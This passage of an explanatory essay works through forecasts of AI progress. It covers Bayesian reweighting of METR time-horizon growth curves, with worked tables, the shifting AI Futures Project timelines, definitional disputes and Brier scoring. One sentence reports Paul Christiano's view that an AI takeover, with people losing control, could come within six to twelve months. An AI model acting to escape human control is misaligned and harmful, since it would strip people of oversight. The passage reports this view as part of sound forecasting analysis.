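Swapping the weights of the steady and superexponential curves, to 20% and 50% respectively, raises the probability of 160 hours by June 2027 only from 42% to 44%, but it raises the probability of 2,000 hours by June 2028 from 40% to 53%. People who disagree about whether growth is superexponential can therefore give almost the same forecast for mid-2027.

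The errors also widen the forecast of the horizon. For the end of June 2027, the three curves alone predict between 83 and 179 hours. With errors included, the 80% range is 50 to 360 hours. For the end of June 2028, that range is 160 to 9,000 hours, or one working month to four and a half working years.

None of the three curves levels off, so a forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a ceiling below 160 hours should multiply both totals by 0.9, which gives 38% and 36%.

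The condition about a deliberate slowdown matters more for the later date, because governments and companies would have longer to agree on one. Suppose a slowdown before June 2028 has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the chance of a 2,000-hour horizon from 40% to 10%. The unconditional probability is then 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). A forecaster should say whether they are giving the 40%, which is conditional on no slowdown, or the unconditional 34%, because a slowdown would void only the conditional forecast.

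### Updating when a new horizon arrives

Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each curve's weight by its likelihood, a measure of how well the curve predicted the new result, and then rescaling the products to add up to 100%. If errors are normally distributed, a result d standard deviations from a curve's prediction gives that curve a relative likelihood of e^(−d²/2).

Suppose METR publishes a horizon of 180 hours at the end of June 2027, with the error still at one doubling.

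| Curve | Old weight | Predicted horizon | Likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 50% | 164 hours | 0.99 | 58% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 20% | 179 hours | 1.00 | 23% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 30% | 83 hours | 0.53 | 19% |

The slow curve loses over a third of its weight. The ratio between the other two curves' weights barely changes because both predictions were well within the error, even though one was within an hour of the result. A result of 180 hours therefore doesn't confirm superexponential growth.

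If the new model's horizon is close to the longest the suite can measure, METR may only be able to give a lower limit. Suppose it reports in June 2027 that the best model's horizon is at least 40 hours. This result had a probability of 98%, 98% and 85% under the three curves, so the weights change only to 52%, 21% and 27%. The result was likely under all three curves, so it does little to show which of them is right.

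Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of a noisy measurement near the top. It came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer on the same suite. A seven-month doubling time predicts an increase of 0.36 doublings, and a 3.6-month doubling time predicts 0.69. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about one doubling. Someone who had considered the two paces equally likely should therefore have raised the probability of the faster one only from 50% to 56%. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

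Cotra revised her forecast by much more than this after Opus 4.6, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, partly because a higher starting point raises a forecast even if the expected pace stays the same.

Harder tasks make each new horizon measurement more informative. The long tasks that METR added in January 2026 significantly narrowed the confidence intervals for the newest models. Measuring several models on such a suite would change the weights more than measuring one, but less than the same number of independent measurements would, because the measurement errors are correlated across models.

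### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The best-known open forecasts predict what AI will be able to replace, and use the time horizon as one piece of evidence. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would internally develop a superhuman coder. The forecast has changed direction twice since then.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability |
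|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Lifland made the first revision within weeks, lengthening his timelines somewhat in response to feedback. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant part of the delay came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The model's central dates in the table come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), who instead attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo's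 own estimate at the time was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

Some of this apparent delay came from comparing different statistics. The Independent describes 2027 as the original forecast's most likely year, which can differ from the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029. Kokotajlo said his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and had since become "a bit longer still".

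The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked three *AI 2027* authors and found that all of them moved their forecasts towards its own later date during 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved theirs earlier again. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. thezvi quotes Lifland as moving his median for this milestone from about 2030 to 2027, which is a real change of mind because the person and the milestone are the same.

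The group said METR's study influenced its forecasts more than any other factor. thezvi objects that the study's result should not have surprised anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. Bayes' rule implies that a result a forecaster already expected should hardly change the forecast. But Kokotajlo had not expected this result, because he had given an acceleration like this a probability of only about 4%.

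The horizon trend alone doesn't support the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. On the three weighted curves, the published 50% horizon at the end of 2027 would be between 150 and 850 hours, or roughly one to five working months. A forecaster who keeps that date must also believe that a horizon of a few months is enough, or that AI will soon speed up research more sharply than is assumed in any of the three curves.

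### Which disagreements are about definitions

A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research but might be poor at other work. The AI Futures Project's later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", covers all white-collar jobs. The project gives a 35–65% chance of reaching that milestone before 2028, which is consistent with a higher chance for the narrower system. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. That claim is about people losing control, so it can't be compared directly with a date for automating research.

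The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and direct a robot that assembles a model car. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give this a later date than a superhuman AI researcher, which needs no robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead predicted METR's 80% time horizon. Those predictions are easy to score but don't give a date when AI will replace people.

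Naam and users of METR's chart disagree partly about definitions, because horizons on METR's tasks and on research inside OpenAI describe different work. But his claim that the gap between the two horizons is widening is a factual one that can turn out true or false.

Other disagreements remain even when forecasters define the milestone in similar ways. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. Kwa's model gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research tasks. The two milestones are similar, so most of the five-year gap reflects different views of how fast research will speed up, although Kwa made his forecast before METR studied Anthropic.

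Horizon forecasts are also easier to check than forecasts of a superhuman researcher. A company might build such a system and use it internally for months before outsiders heard of it. Even in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from readers. A forecast of a superhuman researcher should therefore name who will judge it, such as METR in a later assessment, and say what happens to the forecast if the company refuses access.

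The Brier score of a resolved forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, a forecaster at the top of the AI Futures Project's range (65%) scores 0.12 and one at the bottom (35%) scores 0.42. If it doesn't arrive, the scores are reversed. One such result is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because an event with a 35% chance happens about one time in three. A series of short-range horizon forecasts, each with a stated probability, would give a more useful record well before 2028.
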